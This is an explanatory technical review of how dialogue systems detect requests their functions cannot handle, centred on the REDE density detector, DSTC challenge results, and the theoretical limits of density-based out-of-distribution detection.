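Kim, Eric and colleagues (2020) set the task in *Beyond Domain APIs*. They started with MultiWOZ, a collection of written conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis in Cambridge, UK. Crowd workers chose a point in a conversation where a user might ask about a given subject, such as pets or payment, and wrote the question. Each message from the user or the assistant is a turn, and the detector must decide whether a user's turn needs the booking functions or the documents. In one conversation, the assistant suggests the Lensfield Hotel and the user asks if it has a workout facility. No booking function covers that, so the turn is unsupported, but the hotel's FAQ has the answer.

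Either the system's functions or the documents can handle every turn in the data, so it contains no requests such as asking for a poem. When the system flags a request, it therefore searches the documents instead of apologizing.

The task then became part of the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9), a research competition. A 2021 report by Kim, Eric and colleagues, also titled *Beyond Domain APIs*, describes the data that 24 teams used. The training set has 52,164 supported and 19,184 unsupported turns. The test set has 2,200 supported and 1,981 unsupported ones, and about half of them come from new conversations about San Francisco, a city that doesn't appear in the training data. Because 47% of the test turns are unsupported, a detector that flags every turn as unsupported gets an F1 of 64%.

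### From a turn to a decision

REDE works in four steps.

1. It adapts the encoder to the supported turns. The encoder is a version of DistilBERT, a distilled BERT with 66 million parameters, that others had already trained to produce useful sentence vectors. Training continues on the 52,164 supported turns by hiding 15% of the words and having the network predict them.
2. If a few unsupported turns are available, it uses their mean and covariance to transform every embedding, an operation called whitening. Without any, it skips this step.
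3. It scales each vector to length 1 and fits a Gaussian mixture with one component, which is a single Gaussian, to the supported turns.
4. It flags a new turn if its density is below a threshold.

For the whitening step, let e_1, …, e_M be the embeddings of the M unsupported examples, written as rows. Their mean is μ and their covariance matrix S is

S = (1/M) Σ_i (e_i − μ)ᵀ(e_i − μ) = U Λ Uᵀ

The columns of U are the principal components, and Λ contains the variance along each. The new embedding is

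ẽ = (e − μ) U Λ^(−1/2)

Jin and colleagues kept the first 650 of the embedding's 768 numbers. Surprisingly, the mean and covariance used in this step come from unsupported requests, whereas a Mahalanobis distance measures deviations relative to the spread of supported ones.

A two-dimensional example shows why that can help. Suppose the unsupported examples have a mean of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and two supported turns are at (2, 3) and (−2, 3), which are 67 degrees apart as seen from the origin. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5, which moves the supported turns to (1, 6) and (−1, 6), only 19 degrees apart. Scaling them to length 1 puts them close together on the unit circle. Unsupported turns surround the origin, so scaling scatters them around the circle. A Gaussian fitted to the supported turns can then be narrow.

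Whitening alone would make no difference to a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. If W is an invertible matrix and the supported turns have mean m and covariance C, multiplying every embedding by W changes the covariance to WᵀCW, and the squared distance stays the same:

(e − m)W (WᵀCW)⁻¹ Wᵀ(e − m)ᵀ = (e − m) C⁻¹ (e − m)ᵀ

The benefit must therefore come from scaling the vectors to length 1, dropping 118 components and perhaps using a simpler covariance matrix. Jin and colleagues don't specify the type of matrix, but they say that REDE learns from unsupported turns by updating fewer than 3,000 parameters. That is too few for a full covariance matrix for 650 numbers, which has 211,575 distinct entries. Their count leaves out the 499,200 numbers in the whitening matrix, which are calculated with a formula instead of learned through gradual training.

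With five examples, the covariance matrix is singular, so the formula would divide by zero. In practice, rounding errors usually replace the zero variances with tiny numbers, which gives the directions with no variance enormous weight. Surprisingly, this doesn't seem to have hurt the results. Ten examples vary in at most nine directions, yet F1 rose from 82.2% with the first 50 components to 92.4% with all 768, so much of the benefit came from directions in which the ten examples didn't vary.

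### Results with few unsupported examples

Jin and colleagues compared REDE with classifiers they fine-tuned on both supported and unsupported turns. The table gives F1 on the DSTC9 test set, with unsupported turns as the positive class. All the supported training turns were available in every row, and the rows from 5 to 10,000 are averages over five random samples.

| Unsupported examples | REDE | DistilBERT classifier | RoBERTa-Large classifier |
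|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.95% | – | – |
| 5 | 90.56% | 5.70% | 0.00% |
| 50 | 94.29% | 53.22% | 0.00% |
| 200 | 95.05% | 78.35% | 47.87% |
| 1,000 | 95.74% | 89.14% | 90.76% |
| 10,000 | 96.07% | 94.56% | 95.06% |
| 19,184 | 96.18% | 95.75% | 95.93% |

A graph in the same paper gives slightly different values for REDE, such as 92.9% with 50 examples, but the pattern is the same.

The result in the top row isn't strictly zero-shot. Jin and colleagues used no unsupported turns to build the encoder or the density estimate, but they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a labelled development set of 2,673 unsupported and 6,990 supported turns. They chose the threshold for the five-example result the same way. A company with only five unsupported turns couldn't have done this. It could have chosen a false alarm rate and set the threshold from supported turns alone, but Jin and colleagues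 don't report how well REDE performs under that rule.

The classifiers' scores also make REDE's advantage look larger than it is. An F1 of 0 means that RoBERTa didn't correctly flag a single unsupported turn, which is far worse than flagging everything. With five unsupported examples and 52,164 supported ones, a classifier can get a very low training loss by labeling every turn as supported. Jin and colleagues also suggest that this imbalance caused the low scores, but they don't mention trying either of the usual remedies, which are to give the rare examples more weight or to lower the classifier's threshold using the development set. The comparison at 1,000 examples is more informative, and REDE still leads by five points.

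One-class detection had scored much lower on this task a year earlier. In 2020, Kim and colleagues applied the local outlier factor to BERT embeddings without fine-tuning and got an F1 of 46.9%, against 99.1% for a fine-tuned classifier. Jin and colleagues got 73.8% with the local outlier factor on the DSTC9 test set. Most of the difference between the two local outlier factor scores probably comes from the test sets' different shares of unsupported turns. The 2020 test set has 980 unsupported turns among about 8,350 user turns. Kim and colleagues' recall of 58.1% and precision of 39.3% imply about 880 false alarms, or 12% of the supported turns. The same recall and false alarm rate would give an F1 of about 68% on the DSTC9 test set. REDE's 85.95% is therefore a real improvement over a baseline in the low seventies rather than the forties.

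### Compared with other DSTC9 entries

With all the training data, REDE scored 96.18% and RoBERTa-Large 95.93%. Jin and colleagues describe the RoBERTa classifier as the competition's best model, but in the official results, where Kim and colleagues list each team's best overall entry, 13 of the 24 entries beat 96.18% at detection. An ensemble of four models, three of them RoBERTa variants, scored highest at 99.11%. Its precision and recall imply about 28 missed turns and 7 false alarms, compared with 106 and 43 for REDE.

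REDE is much cheaper to run than such an ensemble, since its encoder is less than a fifth the size of one RoBERTa-Large. But its lead of a quarter of a point over that single model is too small to mean much. It even depends on the number of Gaussian components:

| Components | Development F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.71% | 96.18% |
| 2 | 98.88% | 95.82% |
| 3 | 98.97% | 96.12% |
| 4 | 99.03% | 96.04% |

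Jin and colleagues used one component because it worked best. It did on the test set, but four components worked best on the development set. With two components, REDE would have finished just behind RoBERTa. The differences are tiny, so the number of components and REDE's lead over RoBERTa hardly matter for a working system.

### Questions from Tripadvisor

REDE's advantage is larger on questions from real travellers. Crowd workers wrote the test set's questions from a limited list of FAQ entries, so it covers few topics and varies little in wording. Jin and colleagues collected questions from Tripadvisor's forums and kept 617 that the booking functions can't answer. One traveller asked whether a restaurant has room for a stroller with a sleeping baby. Another question, "How much do you charge for parking?", is close to one the assistant can answer, because it has a function that checks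 whether parking is free.

They edited the questions to sound more like dialogue, but two versions of their paper differ on how much. In the September 2021 version, they say they paraphrased the questions. *Towards Zero- and Few-shot Knowledge-seeking Turn Detection in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, the other version, mentions only minimal edits where needed. Heavier rewriting would have removed more of the forum style that could make these questions easier to detect.

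The researchers combined the 617 questions with the same 2,200 supported turns as before and called the result a contrast set. They used the term loosely, since Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets consist of small edits that change the right answer, while this set takes its unsupported turns from a new source. The table compares results on the two sets for detectors trained on all the data.

| Detector | Test F1 | Test recall | Contrast F1 | Contrast recall |
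|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large classifier | 95.93% | 92.88% | 80.75% | 69.37% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 95.75% | 92.78% | 78.44% | 66.67% |
| REDE | 96.18% | 94.65% | 90.43% | 94.17% |

RoBERTa missed 31% of the travellers' questions, while REDE missed only 6%. This fits the argument for one-class detection, which is that a classifier can miss unsupported requests that differ from its training examples. REDE isn't purely one-class here, because its whitening step used all 19,184 unsupported turns, though only their mean and covariance.

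The new set is an easy test for a density detector, though. All the unsupported turns come from Tripadvisor and none of the supported ones do, so REDE may be detecting the source as well as the need for a document. The set also has no supported requests in unfamiliar wording, so we can't use it to test whether REDE flags unfamiliar wording in general. Someone who types "any cheap digs by the station" wants an ordinary hotel search, but a detector fitted to MultiWOZ might well flag the request. REDE's high recall on unfamiliar questions is useful only if it doesn't also flag requests like this.

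### Which steps matter

REDE's result on the travellers' questions depends on adapting the encoder. Without this adaptation, F1 fell by 2.7 points on the test set, to 93.49%, and by 14.8 points on the contrast set, to 75.65%. That is worse than the RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers in the table above. The density model alone therefore doesn't explain why REDE performs better on new questions. Jin and colleagues don't mention giving the classifiers the same word-prediction training, which might have helped them too.

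The kind of adaptation also matters. When Jin and colleagues replaced word prediction with SimCSE, a contrastive method, F1 was 92.00% on the test set and 74.39% on the contrast set, slightly worse than with no adaptation. In the September version, they suggest that contrastive training spreads the embeddings evenly through the space, whereas a density detector needs the supported turns packed together. They report no measurement of this, but contrastive training on its own also made detection worse on SNIPS in the same group's work on training without intent labels.

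Whitening also lowered F1 on the test set, from 85.95% to 77.1%, when Jin and colleagues fitted it using the mean and covariance of the supported turns. Plots of the first two components suggest why. The unsupported turns fell inside the area covered by the supported ones, whereas fitting whitening to the unsupported turns spread them out and drew the supported ones together. However, two components are a small part of the embedding, and F1 with only those two was 68.6% when whitening was fitted to the supported turns and 78.5% when it was fitted to the unsupported turns.

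The density models differed in accuracy and speed. All four in the next table used the same embeddings, and the times are for all 4,181 test turns.

| Density model | Test F1 | Contrast F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 90.28% | 77.36% | 74.36 s |
| Kernel density, Gaussian | 91.98% | 79.83% | 377.43 s |
| Kernel density, exponential | 92.08% | 79.91% | 373.76 s |
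| Single Gaussian | 96.18% | 90.43% | 0.07 s |

The single Gaussian was the most accurate and about 5,000 times as fast as kernel density estimation, which took about 90 milliseconds per turn, long enough to matter in a live conversation with many users. The Gaussian took less than 0.02 milliseconds, so the encoder would account for nearly all of REDE's running time.

On the contrast set, the other three density models did no better than RoBERTa, although they used the same adapted encoder as REDE. Doing well on that set apparently required both the adapted encoder and the Gaussian.

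### Counting the false alarms

Jin and colleagues report precision and recall but not the number of false alarms. If a detector has recall r and precision P on a set with N unsupported turns, that number is

false alarms = rN (1/P − 1)

The supported turns are the same in both sets, so a detector with a fixed threshold raises the same false alarms on both. The next table gives the calculated results, rounded to whole turns. RoBERTa-Large-NLI is a version of RoBERTa-Large with extra training on pairs of sentences.

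| Detector | False alarms, test set | False alarms, contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large classifier | 15 | 15 |
| RoBERTa-Large-NLI classifier | 10 | 10 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 20 | 20 |
| REDE, single Gaussian | 43 | 87 |
| REDE, one-class support vector machine | 146 | 247 |
| REDE, kernel density, Gaussian | 140 | 208 |
| REDE, kernel density, exponential | 152 | 199 |

The classifiers' counts match exactly, so the supported turns were probably the same. But the count rises for all four density models, and for the single Gaussian it doubles, from 2.0% to 4.0% of supported turns. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to have raised all four. The simplest explanation is that the density detectors used a different threshold on the contrast set, which flagged more turns. Jin and colleagues describe only a threshold chosen on the development set and don't mention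 changing it.

A threshold that flags more turns also catches more unsupported ones. Some of REDE's 25-point lead in recall over RoBERTa may therefore come from the choice of threshold rather than from better separation of supported and unsupported turns. If Jin and colleagues chose the threshold using the contrast set, the 90.43% is also somewhat inflated.

REDE's drop in precision, from 97.8% to 87.0%, is also partly due to the smaller share of unsupported turns, which make up 47% of the test set but only 22% of the contrast set. With fewer correct detections, the same number of false alarms lowers precision more. REDE caught 581 of the 617 questions in the contrast set. With only the 43 false alarms it raised on the test set, its precision would have been 93.1%, and the 44 additional ones account for the rest of the drop. RoBERTa's precision fell from 99.2% to 96.6% with no additional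 false alarms, because it had far fewer unsupported turns to catch and caught a smaller share of them.

REDE is probably better than RoBERTa on this set, but the original threshold might reduce its lead by an unknown amount. If that threshold cut REDE's false alarms from 87 to 43, its F1 would fall to RoBERTa's only if it also lost 134 correct flags, leaving 447 of the 617 questions caught. RoBERTa caught 428 questions with only 15 false alarms, and would have caught more with a threshold that allowed 87. Comparing recall at the same false alarm rate, or reporting AUROC, would have settled how the two methods compare.

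The better detector depends on the share of turns that are unsupported. Suppose 5% of 10,000 turns are unsupported and both detectors keep the recall and false alarm rates they had on the contrast set. REDE would catch 471 unsupported turns with 376 false alarms, for an F1 of 70%. RoBERTa would catch 347 with 65 false alarms, for an F1 of 76%. REDE has the higher F1 only when more than about 8% of turns are unsupported. Many hotel guests ask about parking and pets, so a booking assistant's share might well be higher than that. Each false alarm sends a request such as "book it for two nights" to a document search, which can't make the booking.

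### Spoken requests and opinions

The next competition, DSTC10, used speech. In *How Robust r u?*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) recorded conversations about San Francisco and ran the users' turns through speech recognition software, which got about one word in four wrong. For example, it turned "expensive price range" into "expensive pressure engine". A classifier trained on written turns caught 90.2% of unsupported turns in DSTC9 but only 63.5% in the recordings, while its precision stayed near 99%. Much of the drop came from recognition errors. The researchers recovered some of it by running the classifier on several of the software's guesses at what the user said and flagging the turn if the classifier flagged any of them.

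The final test set has 1,988 turns, of which 683 need documents, according to *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10* (2023). *Knowledge-grounded Task-oriented Dialogue Modeling on Spoken Conversations Track at DSTC10* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same classifier had an F1 of 79.5% on this set, compared with 94.6% on written turns. The best team reached 92.4%. Most teams fine-tuned large language models for each part of the task, and the four top-ranked teams also trained on artificially expanded data. Some teams improved their results by combining several models.

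Speech would probably cause a different error in REDE. The classifier missed unsupported turns because the garbled versions no longer resembled its examples. A density detector fitted to clean text would be more likely to flag garbled versions of supported turns, such as a request for a hotel in the "pressure engine" range. Fitting it to the speech recogniser's output would reduce the problem, but it would also broaden the density, so the detector would accept more unsupported turns.

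DSTC11 moved on to questions of opinion, such as whether a hotel's wifi is reliable, which the assistant answers from customer reviews. In *What do others think?*, Zhao, Gella and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four classifiers to detect these questions and got F1 scores between 99.5% and 99.75%, even though nearly half of the opinion questions in the test set concern aspects that don't appear in training. They caution that such a classifier may work only on this data or similar data. In *Task-Oriented Conversational Modeling with Subjective Knowledge Track in DSTC11*, the competition's organisers, Kim, Gella and colleagues (2023), attribute the high scores to how easy it is to tell opinion questions from other turns. Crowd workers wrote the opinion questions for this dataset, while the other turns come from the original MultiWOZ conversations, so the classifiers may also have picked up differences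 in writing. Nearly every team scored above 99%, so the test can't show whether a density detector would be any better.

### From a separate detector to an agent

Outside research, RAGChain, an open-source library for building systems that search documents, includes REDE as a tool for deciding when to search. According to RAGChain's *REDE Search Detector*, developers provide supported sentences, a few unsupported ones, and validation sentences of both kinds to set the threshold. The threshold therefore depends on labelled examples of what to flag, as it did in the original experiments.

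A system can also decide by looking for the answer. *Unstructured Knowledge Access in Task-oriented Dialog Modeling using Language Inference, Knowledge Retrieval* (2021) describes a DSTC9 entry that first identifies which hotel or restaurant the user means. It then gathers candidate facts from the booking database and the documents, and a classifier selects the one that answers the question. This takes more computation than a density score, but it uses information about what the system can do. For the question about parking charges, it could find that the database records only whether parking is free and that the FAQ gives the price.

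Newer systems often have no separate detector. A language model receives the conversation and a set of tools, one of which searches the documents, and chooses what to do at each turn. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on simulated bank customers with 97 tasks and 698 documents. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only after finding them in the documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's rules for that card and its recent transactions mean the agent has to cancel it instead.

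The best agent in March 2026 completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. When agents received the documents each task needed, the best result was 39.7%, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. Newer models may do better. These scores aren't comparable with REDE's, because an agent succeeds only if the bank's database is exactly right at the end, after an average of nearly ten tool calls. They also don't measure how often an agent made the wrong choice about whether to search. The design removes the fixed list of functions that REDE relies on. In the wallet task, "freeze my card" is an ordinary request with a high density, but the agent still has to read the rules before acting on it.

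## Why low density and lack of support can come apart

A density detector measures how unusual a request is, but developers want to know whether the system can carry it out. Customers may ask for a supported service in unusual words, or for an unsupported one in ordinary words. For example, a customer might ask a bank's assistant to unfreeze a card when it can transfer money and freeze cards but can't unfreeze them.

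| Request | Wording | Supported? | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Transfer £50 to savings" | Usual | Yes | Accepts, correctly |
| "Stick fifty quid in my saver" | Unusual | Yes | Flags, wrongly |
| "Write a poem about otters" | Unusual | No | Flags, correctly |
| "Unfreeze my card" | Usual | No | Accepts, wrongly |

A more accurate density model doesn't remove these two errors. Suppose 10,000 requests include 500 supported ones in unusual wording, 300 unsupported ones in unusual wording and 200 near misses in usual wording. A detector that recognised unusual wording perfectly would flag 800 requests, of which only 300 would be unsupported (a precision of 37.5%). It would also fail to flag any of the 200 near misses.

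Support also depends on things outside the sentence. If the bank adds an unfreeze function, "unfreeze my card" becomes supported, but its embedding and density stay the same until someone refits the detector. In the hotel system, whether the assistant could answer "How much do you charge for parking?" depended on what its database stored. Density is therefore only a proxy for support, and its usefulness depends on how often the two kinds of error occur.

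### Evidence on near misses

Podolskiy and colleagues examined their best detector's errors on CLINC150. It accepted some unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones, such as "read my friend's text message", but some of the worst errors came from mislabelled test data. A request for today's weather forecast was labelled "out of scope", although the dataset has a weather intent. The detector also matched a question about Jennifer Aniston's age to the intent for asking how old the assistant is. The researchers list this with the labelling mistakes, but it looks more like an unsupported request that resembles a supported one, since an assistant that can give its own age may not be able to give an actor's.

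The paper reports both kinds of error from the table above on ROSTD. The detector accepted some unsupported requests because they were too similar in meaning to supported ones, and it rejected some supported test requests because they used different words from the training data. The paper gives no counts, but it describes unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones as the greatest challenge, especially when an assistant supports only one of two related actions.

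Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, measured how much harder such requests are. They first checked 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries and found that only four were about banking and none were about credit cards. A bank that tests its assistant on these queries would learn little about near misses. They therefore built assistants for a single domain and withheld some of its intents. For banking, they kept ten intents, including paying bills and reporting fraud, and deliberately withheld five similar ones, such as freezing an account. They built a credit card assistant the same way, and a larger banking assistant with 50 of Banking77's intents, withholding the other 27 at random.

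The table gives their results for RoBERTa with five training examples per intent. "Handled correctly" means that the system accepted a supported request and chose the right intent.

| Assistant | Unrelated requests caught | Same-domain requests caught | Supported requests handled correctly, unrelated test | Supported requests handled correctly, same-domain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 10 intents | 97.0% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
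| Credit cards, 10 intents | 96.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% | 64.5% |
| Banking, 50 intents | 93.9% | 83.1% | 62.1% | 43.0% |

The first row is the cleanest comparison, because the system handled supported requests equally well in both tests. It missed 3.0% of unrelated requests and 21.6% of same-domain ones. In the other two rows, Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each test, which makes the gap in detection look smaller. Catching the same-domain requests required a stricter threshold, which lowered accuracy on supported requests by 17 to 19 percentage points. They also tuned the threshold on examples from the withheld intents, but a real team wouldn't have examples of requests for functions it hadn't thought of.

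Shared keywords don't fully explain the confusion. The researchers hid the five words that each pair of confused intents most often shared, and the classifier still mixed up most of the pairs. For example, it assigned a question about when to pay a water bill to the bill balance intent with 84% confidence, even with "bill", "pay", "need" and "know" hidden. More training data didn't solve the problem either, since full training raised the classifier's confidence on the withheld intents.

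Zhang and colleagues used softmax confidence, so their figures aren't error rates for a density detector. But a density model fitted to the same fine-tuned embeddings has a similar problem. The encoder can distinguish a request to send a text from a request for a balance just by detecting that the first is about texting. If no supported intent involves reading texts, training doesn't require the encoder to separate "send" from "read", so requests to send a text and to read one can end up with nearly the same embedding and density.

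In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect images of dogs as unfamiliar. The network mapped dogs to almost the same features as cats, and the AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Poor training doesn't explain the failure, since the network had 95% accuracy on its three classes.

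### Semantic and background shift

Supported requests in odd wording are a case of background shift, and near misses are a case of small semantic shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* explains why different scores suit the two. It divides the features of a text into semantic ones, φ_s, which help to predict the class, and background ones, φ_b, which don't. If the two are independent, the density is a product:

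p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b)

A classifier's probability for class y, however, depends only on the semantic part:

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s | y) p(y)

The background term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. A change of style can therefore leave softmax confidence unchanged, but an unusual style lowers the density even if the meaning is ordinary.

Background features also make changes in meaning harder to detect. The paper's simulation used 200 features, of which 40 were semantic and 160 were background in one version. If all of them are independent and Gaussian, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 9 over the 40 semantic features and 20 over all 200. A change in meaning that adds 18 to the squared distance is therefore about two standard deviations if the detector uses only the semantic features, but 0.9 if it uses all 200.

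The researchers then compared the two scores on real text. They computed density with GPT-2, a language model that gives a probability to each word in turn, and the softmax score with RoBERTa. The last column shows the difference between the classifier's accuracy on the new text and on familiar text.

| Familiar text, unfamiliar text | Shift | Density AUROC | Softmax AUROC | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
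| Five news topics, other news topics | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% | No right answer |
| Four kinds of encyclopedia entry, ten others | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% | No right answer |
| Short film reviews, reviews of businesses | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 points |
| Short film reviews, long film reviews | Background | 97.9% | 66.2% | −1.8 points |
| Sentence pairs from SNLI, pairs from RTE | Background | 94.6% | 78.7% | −22.6 points |

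Density did better than softmax in 11 of the 12 background tests, and softmax did better in both semantic tests. Density separated business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, even though the classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews. If a system is meant to flag only the requests it can't handle, nearly all those detections would be false alarms. Softmax scored poorly on the benchmark partly because its high confidence was justified. The researchers conclude that when mainly the background shifts, adapting the classifier may be a better response than detection.

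The rule of using density for background shifts and softmax for semantic ones doesn't fully hold for embeddings. GPT-2's density covers every word of the text, but an embedding's density covers only the information the encoder kept. Fine-tuning on intents removes much of the background, so a Mahalanobis detector on a fine-tuned encoder catches unsupported requests well but background shifts poorly. An encoder that hasn't been fine-tuned has nearly the opposite strengths, as Uppaal and colleagues found with new topics from the same corpus. For a dialogue system, being less sensitive to style is mostly an advantage, because it helps the system accept requests like "stick fifty quid in my saver".

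No score did well when the change was small enough. In one test, people had edited film reviews as little as possible to reverse the opinion. The density score ranked an edited review as more unusual than an original only 53.5% of the time, and the softmax score did so 63.7% of the time. There was little reason to flag the edited reviews, since they were still film reviews with a clear opinion. But an equally small edit can turn "freeze" into "unfreeze", which the system may not support.

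### When unfamiliar data gets a higher density

Besides measuring the wrong thing, density can fail to identify data that anyone would call unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on images of house numbers. The average was 3.46 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for house numbers, where a lower value means a higher density. Over the 3,072 dimensions of an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. A detector that flags low density would therefore accept house numbers more readily than the familiar kind of photograph.

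The failure also occurred in two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five separately trained models didn't help. However, a model trained on house numbers correctly assigned a lower density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

The explanation involves the spread of the data. If p is the model's density and both datasets have the same mean, the difference in average log density is approximately

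½ Tr[ H (Σ_new − Σ_familiar) ]

Here Σ is each dataset's covariance matrix, H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Log density curves downward around a peak, which makes H negative, so new data with a smaller spread gets a higher average density. House numbers had nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variance. Nalisnick and colleagues could also raise an image's density by making it greyer, as the theory predicts. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the problem as most likely when the new data is "simpler" than the familiar data.

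Repetition causes a similar problem for language models. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* describes a test that added "and true is true" five times to sentences from a familiar dataset. GPT-2's density ranked the altered sentences as more unusual only 19.6% of the time, far worse than guessing, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. The figure was 4.5% in another test, which used pairs of sentences where the second repeated most of the first but used an antonym.

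A Gaussian fitted to sentence embeddings can fail in the same way. Suppose unfamiliar requests have the same mean as supported ones in 768 dimensions but only 80% of their variance in every direction. Their average squared distance is 614, against 768 for supported requests, so a detector that accepts squared distances up to 834 will accept practically all the unfamiliar requests. Learned features can also have this problem, as Müller and Hein's black images got small distances because their vectors were short.

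Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test for this problem. A high-dimensional Gaussian has its highest density at the centre, yet almost no samples fall there, because a sample would have to be close to average in every direction at once. Instead of asking whether density is high, the test asks whether it is close to the usual value. For a single request, it accepts x if

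| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε

where H is now the average of −log p over the familiar distribution and ε sets the tolerance. In the 768-dimensional example, a test with 5% false alarms would accept squared distances between about 693 and 847. It would catch more than 99% of the low-variance requests that the ordinary detector accepted. The researchers report that their test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult image cases.

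With fine-tuned sentence embeddings, unsupported requests probably seldom have unusually high density, which is the problem typicality tests address. Podolskiy and colleagues found that unsupported requests varied more than supported ones in the directions that matter, so they tend to fall outside the familiar data. Half of a two-sided test's allowed false alarms also fall on the supported requests with the smallest distances, which may well include those with the most ordinary wording. The test can't detect near misses, because their density is already typical. A team concerned about odd inputs such as repeated or empty text can test for them directly.

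### Density depends on the coordinates

A perfect density model would not settle the matter, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Their argument starts from the fact that density is probability per unit of volume. If an invertible function f stretches the space around a point, the same probability occupies more volume and the density falls. In one dimension, for z = f(x),

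p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) uses an especially simple f. If x follows a bell curve and f is its cumulative distribution function F, then f′(x) = p_X(x) and the new density is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / p_X(x) = 1

Every point now has the same density, so no threshold can separate the centre of the curve from its tails. No information has been lost, because each z still corresponds to exactly one x.

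Other functions reverse the ranking. If f′(x) = p_X(x)², the new density is 1/p_X(x). For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the density at 0 changes from 0.40 to 2.5, and the density at 2 changes from 0.054 to 18.5. A detector that accepted 0 and flagged 2 would do the opposite after the change. Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable f can give points almost any densities. They also proved that two points can exchange densities while the overall distribution stays unchanged. Training an encoder to make its embeddings perfectly Gaussian therefore does not guarantee that unfamiliar requests will be in the tails.

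Rare inputs therefore don't always have low density. In one of their examples, about one pixel in a thousand in an image is white and nearly all the others are black or nearly black. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but their density is as high as that of the dark ones, because the dark ones are spread over a thousand times as much volume. In a dialogue system, an intent with 1% of the traffic and only a few possible wordings could have a higher density than one with 30% of the traffic and hundreds of wordings.

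Linear changes to sentence embeddings, such as rotating or rescaling them, don't affect a refitted Mahalanobis distance, but nonlinear changes do, including scaling every vector to length 1 or choosing another encoder. Still, an encoder's training tends to put sentences with similar meanings close together, which is a reason to expect low density to be informative.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density-based detection depends for its success on prior knowledge, meaning assumptions about the representation, which developers should state and justify. They add that a representation containing only task-relevant information isn't enough, since an invertible change could still rearrange its densities. For a bank's assistant, developers have to justify their assumptions with tests on the kinds of requests it receives.

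### Dividing by a background density

A ratio of two densities avoids the dependence on coordinates. If p is the density of familiar data and q is a background density, changing the coordinates divides both by the same factor:

(p(x) / |f′(x)|) / (q(x) / |f′(x)|) = p(x) / q(x)

The developer then has to choose q, which means guessing explicitly where unfamiliar inputs occur. Using plain density also involves such a guess, because it ranks inputs the same way as a ratio with a uniform q.

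Gangal and colleagues used a likelihood ratio of this kind on requests. They made the noisy copies for the background model by replacing about half the words at random, and the score is the main model's log probability minus the background model's. Suppose a transfer request containing a rare surname gets −30 from the main model and −33 from the background model, while an unsupported request made of common words gets −25 and −22. Plain likelihood ranks the unsupported request higher, but the ratio scores are +3 for the transfer request and −3 for the unsupported one, which is the correct order.

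They tried three ways of choosing replacement words and applied the correction to two kinds of main model, an ordinary language model and a generative classifier. The classifier estimates a sentence's probability under each intent and adds up these probabilities, weighted by how common each intent is. The table gives their results on ROSTD, with false alarms measured at the threshold that catches 95% of unsupported requests.

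| Replacement words | Language model, AUROC | Language model, false alarms | Generative classifier, AUROC | Generative classifier, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No background model | 95.4% | 18.9% | 97.4% | 10.9% |
| All words equally likely | 94.7% | 36.7% | 97.7% | 13.7% |
| In proportion to frequency | 93.6% | 42.2% | 97.9% | 10.6% |
| In proportion to the square root of frequency | 96.4% | 20.1% | 98.2% | 7.4% |

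Ratios outperformed plain likelihood on F1 and AUPR, but not on every metric, although the researchers write that they always do better. For the ordinary language model, two of the three backgrounds lowered AUROC and all three raised false alarms. The generative classifier benefited more consistently. On SNIPS, with about a quarter of the data withheld, the correction raised the language model's AUROC from 81.7% to as much as 94.0%, which it reached with replacements chosen in proportion to frequency. The same choice was the worst for that model on ROSTD, so a team also has to tune the background.

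The equivalent of this ratio for embeddings is Ren and colleagues' relative Mahalanobis distance. It helped on CLINC150 only without fine-tuning, so the reply holds mainly for encoders that have not been fine-tuned. A background model fitted to scrambled supported requests also helps little with near misses. "Unfreeze my card" is likely under the main model, and its words are likely under the background model too. Detecting it would require a q that is high for unsupported requests close to the bank's functions, and estimating such a q requires examples of them.

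### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues combine these objections into a broader one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is unfamiliar increases with

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

A density detector estimates only the denominator. A detector based on a classifier's features estimates even less, because it measures an input's distance from the training data in a space that the network learned for another purpose.

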